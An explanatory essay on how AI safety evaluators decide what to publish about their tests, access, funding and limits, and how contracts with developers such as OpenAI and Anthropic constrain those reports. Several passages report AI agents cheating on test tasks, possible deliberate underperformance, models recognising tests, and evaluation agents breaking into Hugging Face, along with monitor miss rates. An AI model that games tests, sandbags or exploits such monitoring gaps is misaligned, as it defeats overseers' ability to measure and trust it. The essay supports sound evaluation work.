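# How AI safety evaluation organisations decide what to publish about their own capabilities and limits

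## What evaluators know, and who wants to know it

AI safety evaluation means testing AI systems for abilities and tendencies that could do serious harm, such as skill at breaking into computer networks, knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon, or a tendency to act against the wishes of the people in charge. Developers, the companies that build the most advanced systems, do much of this testing themselves. A smaller group of outside organisations, the evaluators, test systems they did not build.

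An outside test is more useful to readers who know how the evaluator reached the result. Evaluators therefore have to decide what to publish about themselves as well as about the model: how their tests work, what access they had, who pays them, what they got wrong and what they could not measure. Publishing everything can spoil a test, help an attacker or break a contract, but readers who see only the headline result cannot judge it.

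### Three kinds of evaluator

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests AI agents, which are models that carry out long computer tasks on their own, to learn whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. Its funding comes from donations by foundations, individuals, pooled funds and the British government's AI Security Institute, plus a small contract from the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies and no gifts from employees of frontier companies, which build the most advanced models. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, earlier wrote that METR was open to gifts from these employees within limits, and she listed them among its conflicting incentives, along with the free use of models that developers provide.

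METR still gets free model access and uses a lot of it. In March 2026, someone stole one of its keys to a developer's public models and ran up about $600,000 worth of usage over three weeks, as METR (2026) reported in a post on two security incidents. METR was slow to notice, partly because its ordinary usage is also very high and partly because the free credits had no spending limit.

METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments. Its home page listed 22 of them in October 2026, 19 labelled "Partnership" and three labelled "No company involvement". Those three cover models from the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen families, which METR could assess without permission because anyone can download and run them.

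Irregular, an Israeli company founded in 2023 as Pattern Labs, sells its testing. Irregular (2025) announced $80 million from investors led by Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures, and put its annual revenue in the millions. The technology news site CTech reported contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic, so some of the developers whose models Irregular tests are also its customers. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Irregular* describes a team that works inside the developers and runs offensive cyber tests before models come out. Sequoia has a financial interest in that description, though it is consistent with the reported contracts.

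The AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the British government, says it has a budget of £66 million a year, priority use of public supercomputers and, through collaboration with companies, access to leading models before release. The government's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), describes a body that would not regulate, declare any system safe or be responsible for release decisions.

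Nonprofits, institutes and commercial evaluators all get early access to a model because a developer agrees to it. An evaluator that embarrasses a developer risks losing that access, and a commercial evaluator also risks losing income. The pressure exists even when the developer doesn't pay the evaluator. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed AI systems in use inside four developers, METR wrote that its need for good working relationships had affected its judgement calls, including how readily it pushed back when developers wanted passages removed.

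### One evaluation, step by step

METR's test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model for programming, is a good example because in November 2025 METR published much of the work behind it.

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max started from two concerns: that AI might speed up AI research more than tenfold, and that an AI system might gather resources and keep itself running without human control. Both are hard to test directly, so METR gives agents software tasks (170 in this case) for which it has estimated how long a skilled person would need, mostly from contractors who did the tasks. It then fits a logistic curve to the agent's successes and failures against task length and finds the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, which it calls the 50% time horizon. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, this was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

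METR also used the tasks to estimate the longest time horizon they could measure. It constructed a hypothetical agent that matched the best real agent's performance on each task, and got a horizon of about 10 hours. This estimate is rough and, by METR's account, too high. Two months later, METR (2026) had enlarged the collection to 228 tasks and increased the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31.

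The *harness* is the software that gives a model its tools, memory, prompts and budget during a test. METR allowed 32 million tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write) per attempt, its largest budget up to then, and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. When it also tried OpenAI's own Codex harness, the estimated time horizon dropped below one hour. METR suspected that OpenAI had designed Codex for a different style of work, and it could not run the two harnesses on exactly the same tasks. Still, a gap that large means that a time horizon describes a model and a harness together, so it is of little use to a reader who doesn't know which harness was used.

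*Elicitation* means getting a model to show the most it can do. Evaluators do this by rewording prompts, adjusting settings, training the model further or removing its safeguards. In the AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before 2025, staff conceded that they had a long way to go before they could claim to get close to what a well-motivated user might get out of a model. In July 2026, AISI warned that low-budget tests can underestimate a model's abilities in cyberattacks, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

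An evaluator can also overstate a model's ability by tuning prompts on the same questions that later produce the published score. *Best Practice*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, therefore recommends tuning on roughly 70–80% of the items and leaving the rest untouched until the final run. The network has ten members, including the UK, the US and the EU. METR relied on OpenAI's statement that it had shared every technique it knew of that would drastically improve the model's performance. METR told its readers that it had not verified this.

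Scoring involves considerable judgement. Models sometimes exploit a flaw in the test environment instead of solving the task, and METR treats this as cheating. An automated monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs, and METR's staff read those and confirmed 14. Marking the 14 as failures cut the horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to the published figure. Staff also read failed runs and found seven problematic tasks that were ambiguous or assumed tools the agent lacked. Excluding those seven raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes.

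None of this changed METR's conclusion in 2025, but by the following June the measurement depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) estimated a time horizon of 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if the cheating runs were excluded, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. It considered none of the three a robust measurement. Had METR published only the first, which follows its standard method, readers would not have known that a different scoring rule could raise the estimate more than twentyfold.

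Evaluators can find cheating by examining the *transcript*, the full record of what a model wrote and did in one run. METR examined 81 transcripts of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that included the model's written reasoning, some by eye and some with a monitor, partly to look for signs that the model was underperforming on purpose. The monitor flagged seven, all false alarms. But in an earlier trial, the same kind of monitor had detected only 79% of artificial examples of reasoning that showed deliberate underperformance, so METR knew it could miss about one in five cases even when the written reasoning contained the evidence. METR also expected that a model like this one could easily work out that it was in a METR test.

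Finally, there is the *report*, which evaluators may have little time to prepare. METR got an early version of the model on 4 November and what turned out to be the final version on 7 November. On 12 November it learned that a bug might have distorted the results and that it should ideally rerun the tests. Two days later it sent a preliminary draft to OpenAI, which had a right of review under a confidentiality agreement. The developer also publishes its own *system card* at release, which reports the model's tests and safeguards. An outside evaluator's findings may appear in the system card, in the evaluator's own report, or in both.

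### An evaluator's own capabilities and limitations

By the end of those two weeks, METR knew a good deal about its own capabilities and limits as well as about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. An evaluator's capabilities and limits, such as which behaviours its tests can detect and how often they miss them, determine how far readers can rely on its results. The 79% above is a measure of this kind, and it is one of the most useful numbers in the report.

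To evaluate a model, AISI wants a version without its trained refusals, the ability to switch safeguards on and off, the means to train the model further, and regular talks with the developer's technical staff. It expects its automated tests to take a few days and its deepest tests, which involve outside experts and sometimes human volunteers, to take several weeks. An evaluator with less access or less time may find less. Expertise also limits what a report can cover, since an organisation full of software engineers may have nobody who can grade an answer about virology. METR's 2025 assessment did not cover chemical or biological weapons, persuasion or other kinds of misuse, and METR listed these gaps.

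The other facts are less flattering to publish. One is security, meaning how well the evaluator protects the keys, data and secrets that developers entrust to it. In May 2026 METR discovered that a flaw in its public transcript viewer had put some sensitive model data within reach of outsiders, although it believes that no attacker took any. Conflicts of interest belong here, and so do past errors, from broken tasks to tests that harm someone outside the laboratory. (After agents in an OpenAI evaluation broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face in July 2026, METR made a first scan of its own tests and reported no evidence of anything similar.)

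Evaluators don't treat everything they know as public by default. METR's policy (2026) sorts its information into six confidentiality levels and covers its access to unreleased models, its relationships with developers, its policy work and its funding.

### The readers

The *public* mostly wants to know how far to trust a headline. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR told these readers that OpenAI could legally have blocked some of the report's conclusions and that nobody should mistake the evaluation for formal oversight. *Governments* want early warning and a basis for rules. Officials need to know whether "no dangerous ability found" means that the evaluator searched thoroughly or that it had only three days and a restricted model.

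*Funders* decide whether to fund the work for another year, and an organisation that reports on its own progress has reason to present it favourably. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June calls the organisation's Frontier Risk Report the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic AI risk to date. That may well be true, but it would help a funder to also read what METR admits in the risk report about working relationships and judgement calls.

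The *developer* can use a detailed report to repair safeguards and check its own tests against someone else's, but also to learn how to pass the evaluation. AISI wanted guarantees that companies would not log its tests, and it was looking for a way to share enough for them to trust and act on a result without revealing its full method. *Other evaluators* want the details AISI would withhold. They need the prompts, settings, failed attempts and exact model version, and the International Network warns that without such records even complete logs may be impossible to interpret later.

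*Attackers* also read what evaluators publish. Some of what an evaluator knows is an *information hazard*, true information whose spread could cause harm, such as a working method for removing a model's safeguards. The evaluator can also be a target. In May 2026, hackers who seemed to want money, and perhaps access to frontier models, probed METR's systems with the help of AI agents and tried to trick its staff into giving up their credentials. If an evaluator announces that it holds keys to unreleased models and has yet to hire a full-time security engineer, that information is useful to both donors and thieves. METR published roughly this almost four months after the attack, after strengthening its defences and showing the post to several AI companies.

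The last readers are future models, since text on the open web ends up in their training data. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Barnes described a model that reasons at length before it answers, recognises a METR test from the internet and considers what impression to give. Reports about the tests raise the same concern, at least in principle, because a precise account of what a monitor misses could reach the models it will later have to watch.

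### Publishing a task in full

The conflict between what these readers want is clearest in a single task. In one of METR's tasks, an agent must build an expert player for a novel board game. If METR published the instructions, the files, the scoring program and a good solution, another evaluator could try the task, confirm that the scoring accepts sound answers and check that the instructions don't require anything the agent's tools can't do. METR found this last kind of fault in its seven problematic tasks, and removing those tasks raised the time horizon by about 28%. Anyone without access to the tasks has to trust METR's count of the faulty ones.

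But a developer could train its next model on the published files, either deliberately or by accident as part of a large collection of web pages. Researchers call this contamination. That model would then do very well at the board game because the game was no longer novel. The International Network's guidance recommends keeping questions or answers private to lower this risk. It also recommends that evaluators document their work so that others can judge whether a test was fair. Both pieces of advice are sound, but an evaluator can't fully follow both with the same task.

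## Agreeing with the developer what may be published

An evaluator signs an agreement with the developer before testing an unreleased model, and that agreement largely determines what the evaluator can later publish. Both sides do better to settle the publication terms before testing. Once the results are in, the developer knows which sentences it would like to remove, and the evaluator knows that it could lose access to the next model by objecting.

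The terms that matter most to readers cover who approves publication, what is confidential and for how long, who pays, how much the evaluator gets to see, and whether the evaluator may reveal that something is missing.

### Who approves publication

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the agreements that the company's outside testers sign. The publication clause lets an evaluator use its results for research and academic publication if the use isn't commercial, the text discloses no confidential information without OpenAI's written permission, and OpenAI approves the text in writing before it appears. Even a report that contains nothing confidential therefore needs OpenAI's approval.

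OpenAI says it has to check publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. It also says that non-disclosure agreements let it share private information with testers, and that it wants publications to improve the understanding of safety without giving away its intellectual property. There's a good case for some kind of review, because an evaluator can misidentify the model version it tested or miss a setting that distorted the results, and the developer may be the only one who can tell.

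But a right of approval goes further than a factual check. The published clause doesn't limit the grounds on which OpenAI may refuse, and it sets no deadline for an answer. A developer that disliked a conclusion could leave the draft unanswered until the model had been on sale for months. OpenAI points to three reports that were published after its review: METR's and Irregular's on GPT-5, and one on the o1 model by Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers. These examples show that OpenAI does approve reports, but not how many it refused or how much the evaluators toned down in advance.

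An evaluator can get most of the benefit of a factual check without giving up control of its report by sending the developer a draft, allowing a fixed number of days for comments and deciding for itself what to change. A developer that accepts this will still want a separate right to remove trade secrets. The definition of "confidential" is then very important, because it determines what the developer can remove.

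### What counts as confidential, and for how long

OpenAI's definitions are broad. Confidential information includes its non-public models, everything those models write, and any work that the evaluator produces by using them. One excerpt goes further and includes all of the evaluator's work product, along with the terms of the agreement itself. The scores, the transcripts and the analysis therefore start out as OpenAI's confidential information, even though the evaluator produced them with its own tests. And an evaluator with a thin report couldn't quote the clause that made it thin. (OpenAI's decision to publish the excerpts presumably frees evaluators to discuss those passages, since the contract exempts information that has become public. It doesn't free them to discuss the rest.)

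Whether a model counts as non-public depends on the date the evaluator proposes to publish. If OpenAI has released the model by then, the definition no longer covers its outputs. However, the definition treats each version and snapshot separately, and evaluators often test early ones. METR had an early version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for three days before it got what turned out to be the final one. If an early snapshot did something alarming and the developer trained the behaviour away before release, the finding would stay confidential because the public would never get that snapshot.

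A developer can reasonably object that results from an abandoned version would mislead customers about the product and show rivals how its training is going. The concern about customers is mostly right, but for people worried about what AI companies run internally, the abandoned version may be more informative than the released one because it shows what the company's training methods can produce. An evaluator could ask permission to describe such a finding in general terms, with a note that the released model no longer behaves this way.

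In one excerpt, the duty of secrecy ends two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets, which stay confidential for as long as they remain trade secrets. Companies have a legitimate interest in keeping a training technique from competitors for that long, but two years is a very long time to withhold a safety finding. METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 and the far more capable GPT-5.6 Sol only seven months later, so a warning delayed by two years would concern a model that hardly anyone still used.

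The same excerpt lifts the duty for noncommercial research on any version that OpenAI has made generally available. Under these terms an evaluator could wait for the release, repeat its tests on the public model and publish those results. But the warning would come late, and the results would come from a model with its safeguards switched on. The publication clause contains no such exemption. OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, and they probably come from different agreements, since they use different names for the outside party ("Supplier" and "Researcher"). An evaluator therefore has to check which terms its own agreement contains.

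Another exception allows disclosures that a law or court requires, as long as the evaluator tries to limit them and lets OpenAI take part in the proceedings. The excerpts contain no exception for voluntarily warning a government. An evaluator that tests for biological or cyber risks has good reason to ask for one, because it might find something urgent that no law requires it to report.

### Who pays

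OpenAI offers all its outside assessors money, free or subsidised use of its models, or both. It never makes payment depend on the result, and it argues that testing organisations need stable funding. This is a fair point, since the most thorough tests take specialists several weeks. But even payment on these terms can influence an evaluator that hopes for another contract.

Some evaluators decline payment. METR describes its risk assessments as uncompensated, but OpenAI counts free use of its models as compensation, so METR's free tokens would qualify under OpenAI's definition. Neither definition is dishonest, but a reader who sees only the word "uncompensated" could misunderstand it. Evaluators would be clearer if they reported money and free model use separately. METR also promises to disclose in each assessment any conflict of interest that it couldn't remove.

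According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, will pay the consulting company Accenture directly for evaluation and is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funds. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that organisations working inside AI companies shouldn't have other significant business with them. Accenture is a good example of why, because it already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. Even if the evaluation fee had no effect on its judgement, Accenture would have a commercial reason to want Anthropic's products to look safe.

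### How much the evaluator gets to see

An evaluator with the least access can only send messages to a finished model and read the replies. With more access, it can also use versions without safeguards and read the model's raw reasoning. With the most access, it can also see internal documents, source code and training data, and talk to staff.

By default, OpenAI gives testers models that are released or ready for release, and it gives deeper access when a test requires it. For GPT-5 it supplied early versions, some internal test results and models with fewer safeguards. Several organisations could read the model's reasoning, so they could look for signs that it was underperforming on purpose. Where needed, OpenAI also agreed to retain no data from the tests. This protects the evaluator, because a developer that keeps the test questions could train on them.

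Sometimes a developer asks outsiders to review its own experiment instead of testing a model. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, OpenAI trained a version to be as dangerous as possible and used it to estimate what a malicious user could achieve. It judged that few outside organisations had the equipment to repeat this, so it asked outside reviewers to assess its methods. It then published the recommendations it had adopted and its reasons for rejecting the others. Evaluators could ask for a similar public response in any agreement, so that readers learn something even when the evaluator's own report is short.

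Developers hesitate to give evaluators more access because each extra kind creates another way for secrets to leak. Evaluators want more access because a negative result based on shallow access can be almost worthless. But greater access also makes publication harder. An evaluator that only sends messages to a model can show readers most of its evidence, whereas one that reads internal documents may reach a better-founded conclusion but be unable to show readers the evidence for it.

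### METR's agreements from 2023 to 2026

METR first tested unreleased models, GPT-4 and Claude, in 2023, entirely under non-disclosure agreements. It had neither the right nor the duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and nobody formally expected the results to affect a release. In the GPT-4 test, the team couldn't train the model further and never had the final version. Some people still believed that METR was auditing the companies and would raise the alarm if it found something serious. METR later said that the tests were informal pilots or research collaborations, that nobody should say it had audited either model, and that the work had provided no meaningful oversight.

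By August 2025, METR could publish its own report on GPT-5 after OpenAI had cleared the report for confidentiality and accuracy. This was a large improvement for readers, although OpenAI still made the final decision on what METR could publish.

Two months later METR reviewed a report by Anthropic on the risk of sabotage, meaning that a model might secretly undermine the work people give it. This time METR assessed the company's argument instead of building its own. It read the report without redactions, received existing internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. It tried to mark each conclusion that relied on this private evidence. METR agreed with Anthropic's assessment of the risk and praised the openness about redactions as a major improvement in how developers treat outside reviewers.

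A weakness of this kind of review is that the developer could read the criticism, quietly repair the weak parts of its argument, and then present the review as approval of the original report. METR handled this well in March 2026. Anthropic had given it two versions of the sabotage report for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March. METR (2026) published a review of each, with an appendix on the differences, and recommended the review of the February version because it covered the report as METR originally received it. It also promised a further review if the public text changed in ways that affected its opinion. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the March version, includes a synopsis of what Anthropic redacted from the public version.

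In May 2026 METR (2026) followed the same procedure for Anthropic's case about the risk of catastrophe from models that automate AI research. It published its original review and an updated one covering the changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report.

In its May review, METR noted that Anthropic hadn't asked it to comment on any specific redactions. It also noted that the company's report relied heavily on private evidence, including internal tests and a staff survey, which readers saw only in summary. METR did not examine whether leaving that evidence out was appropriate. Agreements that cover only redactions are not enough, because a developer can leave evidence out of a report instead of redacting it. An evaluator should therefore also ask for the right to comment on evidence that the developer summarised or omitted.

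### No veto, but a silent exit

In the Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. Each company gave METR private information and access to its most capable internal models. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report.

None of the four companies had the right to approve that public report. METR contrasted this with earlier arrangements that required it to submit certain evaluations for approval. A week before the planned publication date, it sent the companies a courtesy draft, explicitly as notice and not as a request for permission. It made minor edits in response, to correct facts or add information.

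Each company could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about itself. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it conceded that this was a subjective judgement. The companies removed some interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and METR didn't mark those removals in the text.

METR says it also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the assessment, and tried not to invite conspicuous comparisons between the companies. It listed these omissions among the effects of its need for good working relationships. Careful editing would also remove indefensible claims, but METR didn't report cutting weak claims that flattered the companies. If it applied the stricter standard only to criticism, the report is somewhat more favourable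 to the companies than the evidence supports. It also gave readers little help in identifying the company with the weakest safeguards. METR stands by its conclusions, and its admission at least lets readers adjust for the bias.

The most important protection was the right to a *silent exit*. Until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could leave for any reason without the public finding out. Companies understandably wanted this, because the process had no established template and a company that joined voluntarily might otherwise look worse than a competitor that had refused from the start. METR needed the companies to join, and an assessment of four companies with an exit clause may well be more useful than no assessment.

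Still, a silent exit can mislead readers even if every sentence in the final report is true. In an invented example, 100 of 400 companies have a bad finding, such as a monitoring system that often fails. Half of those 100 leave, and so do 5% of the other 300, for unrelated reasons.

| | Bad finding | No bad finding | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Start the assessment | 100 | 300 | 400 |
| Leave silently | 50 | 15 | 65 |
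| Stay and appear in the report | 50 | 285 | 335 |

Of the 335 companies that remain, 50 (about 15%) have a bad finding. The report would be correct about those 335, but a reader who took them to represent the industry would think 15% of companies had the problem, when the true figure is 25%.

The example also shows why companies want to be able to leave silently. Of the 65 that leave, 50 (about 77%) have a bad finding. If the evaluator published the names of those that left, people would be right to suspect them, and the 15 companies that left for innocent reasons would suffer too.

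A compromise is to publish how many companies left but not their names. If readers knew that 400 companies started, that 65 left and that 50 of those remaining had a bad finding, they could work out that the true share with a bad finding lay between 12.5%, if none of the leavers had one, and about 29%, if all of them did. This works less well in an industry with a handful of leading companies, where readers might quickly guess which one had left. Readers of METR's report know that four companies stayed, but METR could not have told them if a fifth had left.

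The companies METR assessed could withdraw until they approved the disclosure of their information. That approval came after the private reports, so a company could read METR's findings about itself before deciding whether to stay. An evaluator could reduce the bias by ending the option to withdraw before it delivers the private report. A company that already knows its own weaknesses might still leave early, but it could no longer leave in response to the evaluator's findings.

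### Saying that something is missing

The Frontier Risk Report opens with a *redaction summary statement*, in which an evaluator tells readers whether the removed material mattered to its conclusions. METR wrote that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except in the places the report marked.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR reported that it had been free to share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The assessment includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and couldn't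 discuss.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reported that the redactions limited how METR could present its more detailed estimates, and that METR's team was uncertain and partly divided. Outsiders who doubt the figure can't check it, though they at least know from the summary statement that they can't.

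Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could also show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. The argument is plausible, but Anthropic also has a financial reason to withhold the same information, so outsiders can't tell which motive led to a particular redaction.

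Developers can also object to disclosing redactions because describing what was removed can reveal it. METR acknowledged that some of Anthropic's redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing what the company had asked it to remove. An agreement can allow for this by letting the evaluator state only the general kind of evidence removed and its importance. Saying nothing about a redaction is much worse, because readers will assume that a report without visible gaps is complete.

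An evaluator that has read the private text can also tell readers whether the public version is fair. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how METR did this with Anthropic's risk report of August 2026. Anthropic wrote publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, though "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, although it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from Anthropic's figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's public statement was accurate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean a factor of 1.3.

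### What embedded evaluators may publish

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to place outside evaluators inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, pledged to do the same. The promises left open what these *embedded evaluators* could publish, and the companies and evaluators soon disagreed about it. According to a Reuters story that NDTV published as *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, both companies had sought significant control over publication because they feared for their trade secrets. One person familiar with the talks said that information a company considers crucial intellectual property can also be what an evaluator needs to judge a risk.

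Anthropic announced its terms in October. It explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. Instead, evaluators would see the private information and share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public.

How freely they can do so depends on the evaluator. Anthropic is developing three tiers:

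- Evaluators with the least access carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, started here with a review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter in Anthropic's August risk report.
- Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, which they may challenge in public.
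- METR has access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, with publication rights similar to those of the middle tier. Six of its staff received company laptops and office space.

Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material. These terms are considerably better than those for METR's November report, which let Anthropic redact anything non-public. McCandlish said the November work had begun long before the embedded scheme and was separate from it.

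The value of the new terms depends on how narrow the categories of removable information are. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture among the things Anthropic may ask METR to remove. NDTV lists the same three as things METR can't see at all, in which case the right to remove them would hardly matter. Neither account makes clear whether Anthropic could again remove the evidence of what is speeding up its research. METR's first report under these terms should help clarify this.

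Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, where regulators station permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. The comparison fits METR's access better than its power, because Anthropic chose METR and takes part voluntarily, while a bank can't dismiss its inspectors.

OpenAI followed on 16 November 2026 with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results after "responsible disclosure periods". In computer security, this phrase usually means a delay that gives a company time to fix a flaw before others learn of it. Such a delay makes sense for a hole in a monitoring system but much less for a conclusion about how well the company manages risk, so an evaluator would want the agreement to separate the two.

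The organisations' terms with OpenAI differ. Apollo's terms, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, provide for two reports and allow redactions. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that Goodfire will publish what it discovers, although its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. METR will assess alignment (whether models do what their developers intend) and the monitoring of OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (a form of training by trial and reward).

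Critics focused on access. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI can in many cases approve the individual members of a research team and choose which staff they talk to. It can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, and it acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but much of the magazine's criticism rests on terms that OpenAI and the assessors published. Mowshowitz welcomed the scheme and called the four organisations good choices, but concluded that it fell short of Altman's promise.

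Conversations with staff are a particular problem because employees often know which questions an outsider should ask. According to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, a copy of an NPR story, if an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's evaluators, they have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, also objected that none of the four could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It added that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and can request statements from the company about things they learn informally. Such statements could help with publication by giving evaluators something they can cite.

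METR had asked developers in October to allow private interviews with staff. An episode at OpenAI shortly before it announced its terms suggested why privacy matters. OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information, but two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a copy of a CNBC report. OpenAI disputed this. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones for messages to third parties. If that fear is widespread, evaluators will learn less from the staff they are allowed to interview, whatever the contract lets them publish.

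## Sorting information by sensitivity and reader

An agreement with a developer limits what an evaluator may publish, but the evaluator must still decide what to publish and who should receive the rest. A prompt that bypasses a model's safeguards would be dangerous on a public website, yet the engineers who can repair those safeguards need to see it. Evaluators can handle such cases by sorting information into *disclosure tiers* according to who may see it. The usual tiers are the public, trusted organisations (such as government agencies and other evaluators) and the developer alone.

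### A procedure for sorting

An evaluator can sort what it learned from a test in six steps:

1. List the items in small pieces. "Results" is too large an item, because an overall score may be safe to publish when the answers behind it aren't.
2. For each group of readers, write down what harm they could do with the item and what good.
3. Assign the most open tier in which the good outweighs the harm. If only part of an item is dangerous, split it.
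4. Name the person who makes the decision.
5. Set a review date, or an event such as the model's release that triggers a review.
6. Record the reason.

It matters to record why information is withheld, because some reasons for secrecy last longer than others. A weakness in a model's safeguards becomes much less dangerous once the developer fixes it, but a test question stays sensitive for as long as the evaluator wants to use it on new models. If information is marked only as "sensitive", nobody can tell a year later whether the restriction still makes sense.

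Evaluation organisations shouldn't count their own embarrassment as a harm when deciding what to withhold. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022), written for the staff of an AI alignment startup, restricted information that could speed up the development of very capable AI, but explicitly exempted information that would only damage the company's reputation. Evaluators need this rule at least as much, because the facts that embarrass them, such as faulty tasks or weak security, are often the ones readers need to judge the results.

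### What belongs in each tier

The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* of 2025 sets out tiers for biology evaluations. The Forum is an industry body for companies that build frontier models, and the tiers reflect its members' preliminary thinking after discussions with experts. They cover 18 kinds of information:

| Tier | Readers | Information |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everyone | Research question; scientific field; outline of methods; methods of public benchmarks; results of public benchmarks; participants' background; models tested†; example tasks†; method of analysis†; main findings†; limitations |
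| 2 | Trusted networks | Full threat models†; detailed methods; detailed analysis of results†; outline of model enhancements† |
| 3 | The developer and, where appropriate, government | Specific weaknesses of a model†; training data; private datasets |

A threat model is an account of how someone could use AI to cause harm. Model enhancements are the tools, extra training and other aids that evaluators use in elicitation. The dagger marks eight kinds of information whose tier depends on what the test finds. For example, an evaluator would normally publish its main findings, but not a finding that confirms a new biological threat. The Forum adds in footnotes that evaluators may also want to be vaguer about the subfield and the participants after some results.

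Restrictions can also be temporary. The Forum suggests sharing a weakness more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months. An evaluator can tell trusted organisations straight away that a weakness exists, as long as it doesn't name the model or describe the method.

The experts disagreed most about elicitation. Many wanted evaluators to publish the details, but the Forum found too little consensus to put them in the first tier. As a compromise, evaluators could publish how many hours they spent on elicitation and their general approach, such as giving the model tools. They should do at least this much, because a score means little without information about elicitation, as METR's trial of OpenAI's Codex harness showed.

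Canada's AI Safety Institute, which is housed in the government department ISED, offers broader guidance in *What information should AI evaluators share?* The guidance distinguishes the same three audiences, but ISED tells evaluators to publish as much as possible and to deliberately withhold particular things, such as datasets that contain dangerous knowledge and techniques for defeating safeguards. Under the Forum's rule, by contrast, an evaluator shares information more widely only when it is highly confident that this will do no harm.

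The two defaults lead to different decisions when nobody knows how dangerous an item is. The Frontier Model Forum's caution is defensible in biology, where the worst outcome is a pandemic and nobody can take back a published method. It would be a poor rule for most other tests, because evaluators can rarely be highly confident that a detailed report is harmless. The Forum's members also benefit commercially from secrecy, and the Forum gives proprietary concerns as one reason for keeping training data private. An evaluator that adopts these tiers should record commercial reasons for secrecy separately from safety reasons, so that it doesn't present one as the other.

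ISED also sets a minimum for every public report: the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limitations, and any conflicts of interest. The Forum's 18 items don't include conflicts of interest. If a dataset has to stay secret, the evaluator should at least describe how it built and checked the data, perhaps with synthetic examples.

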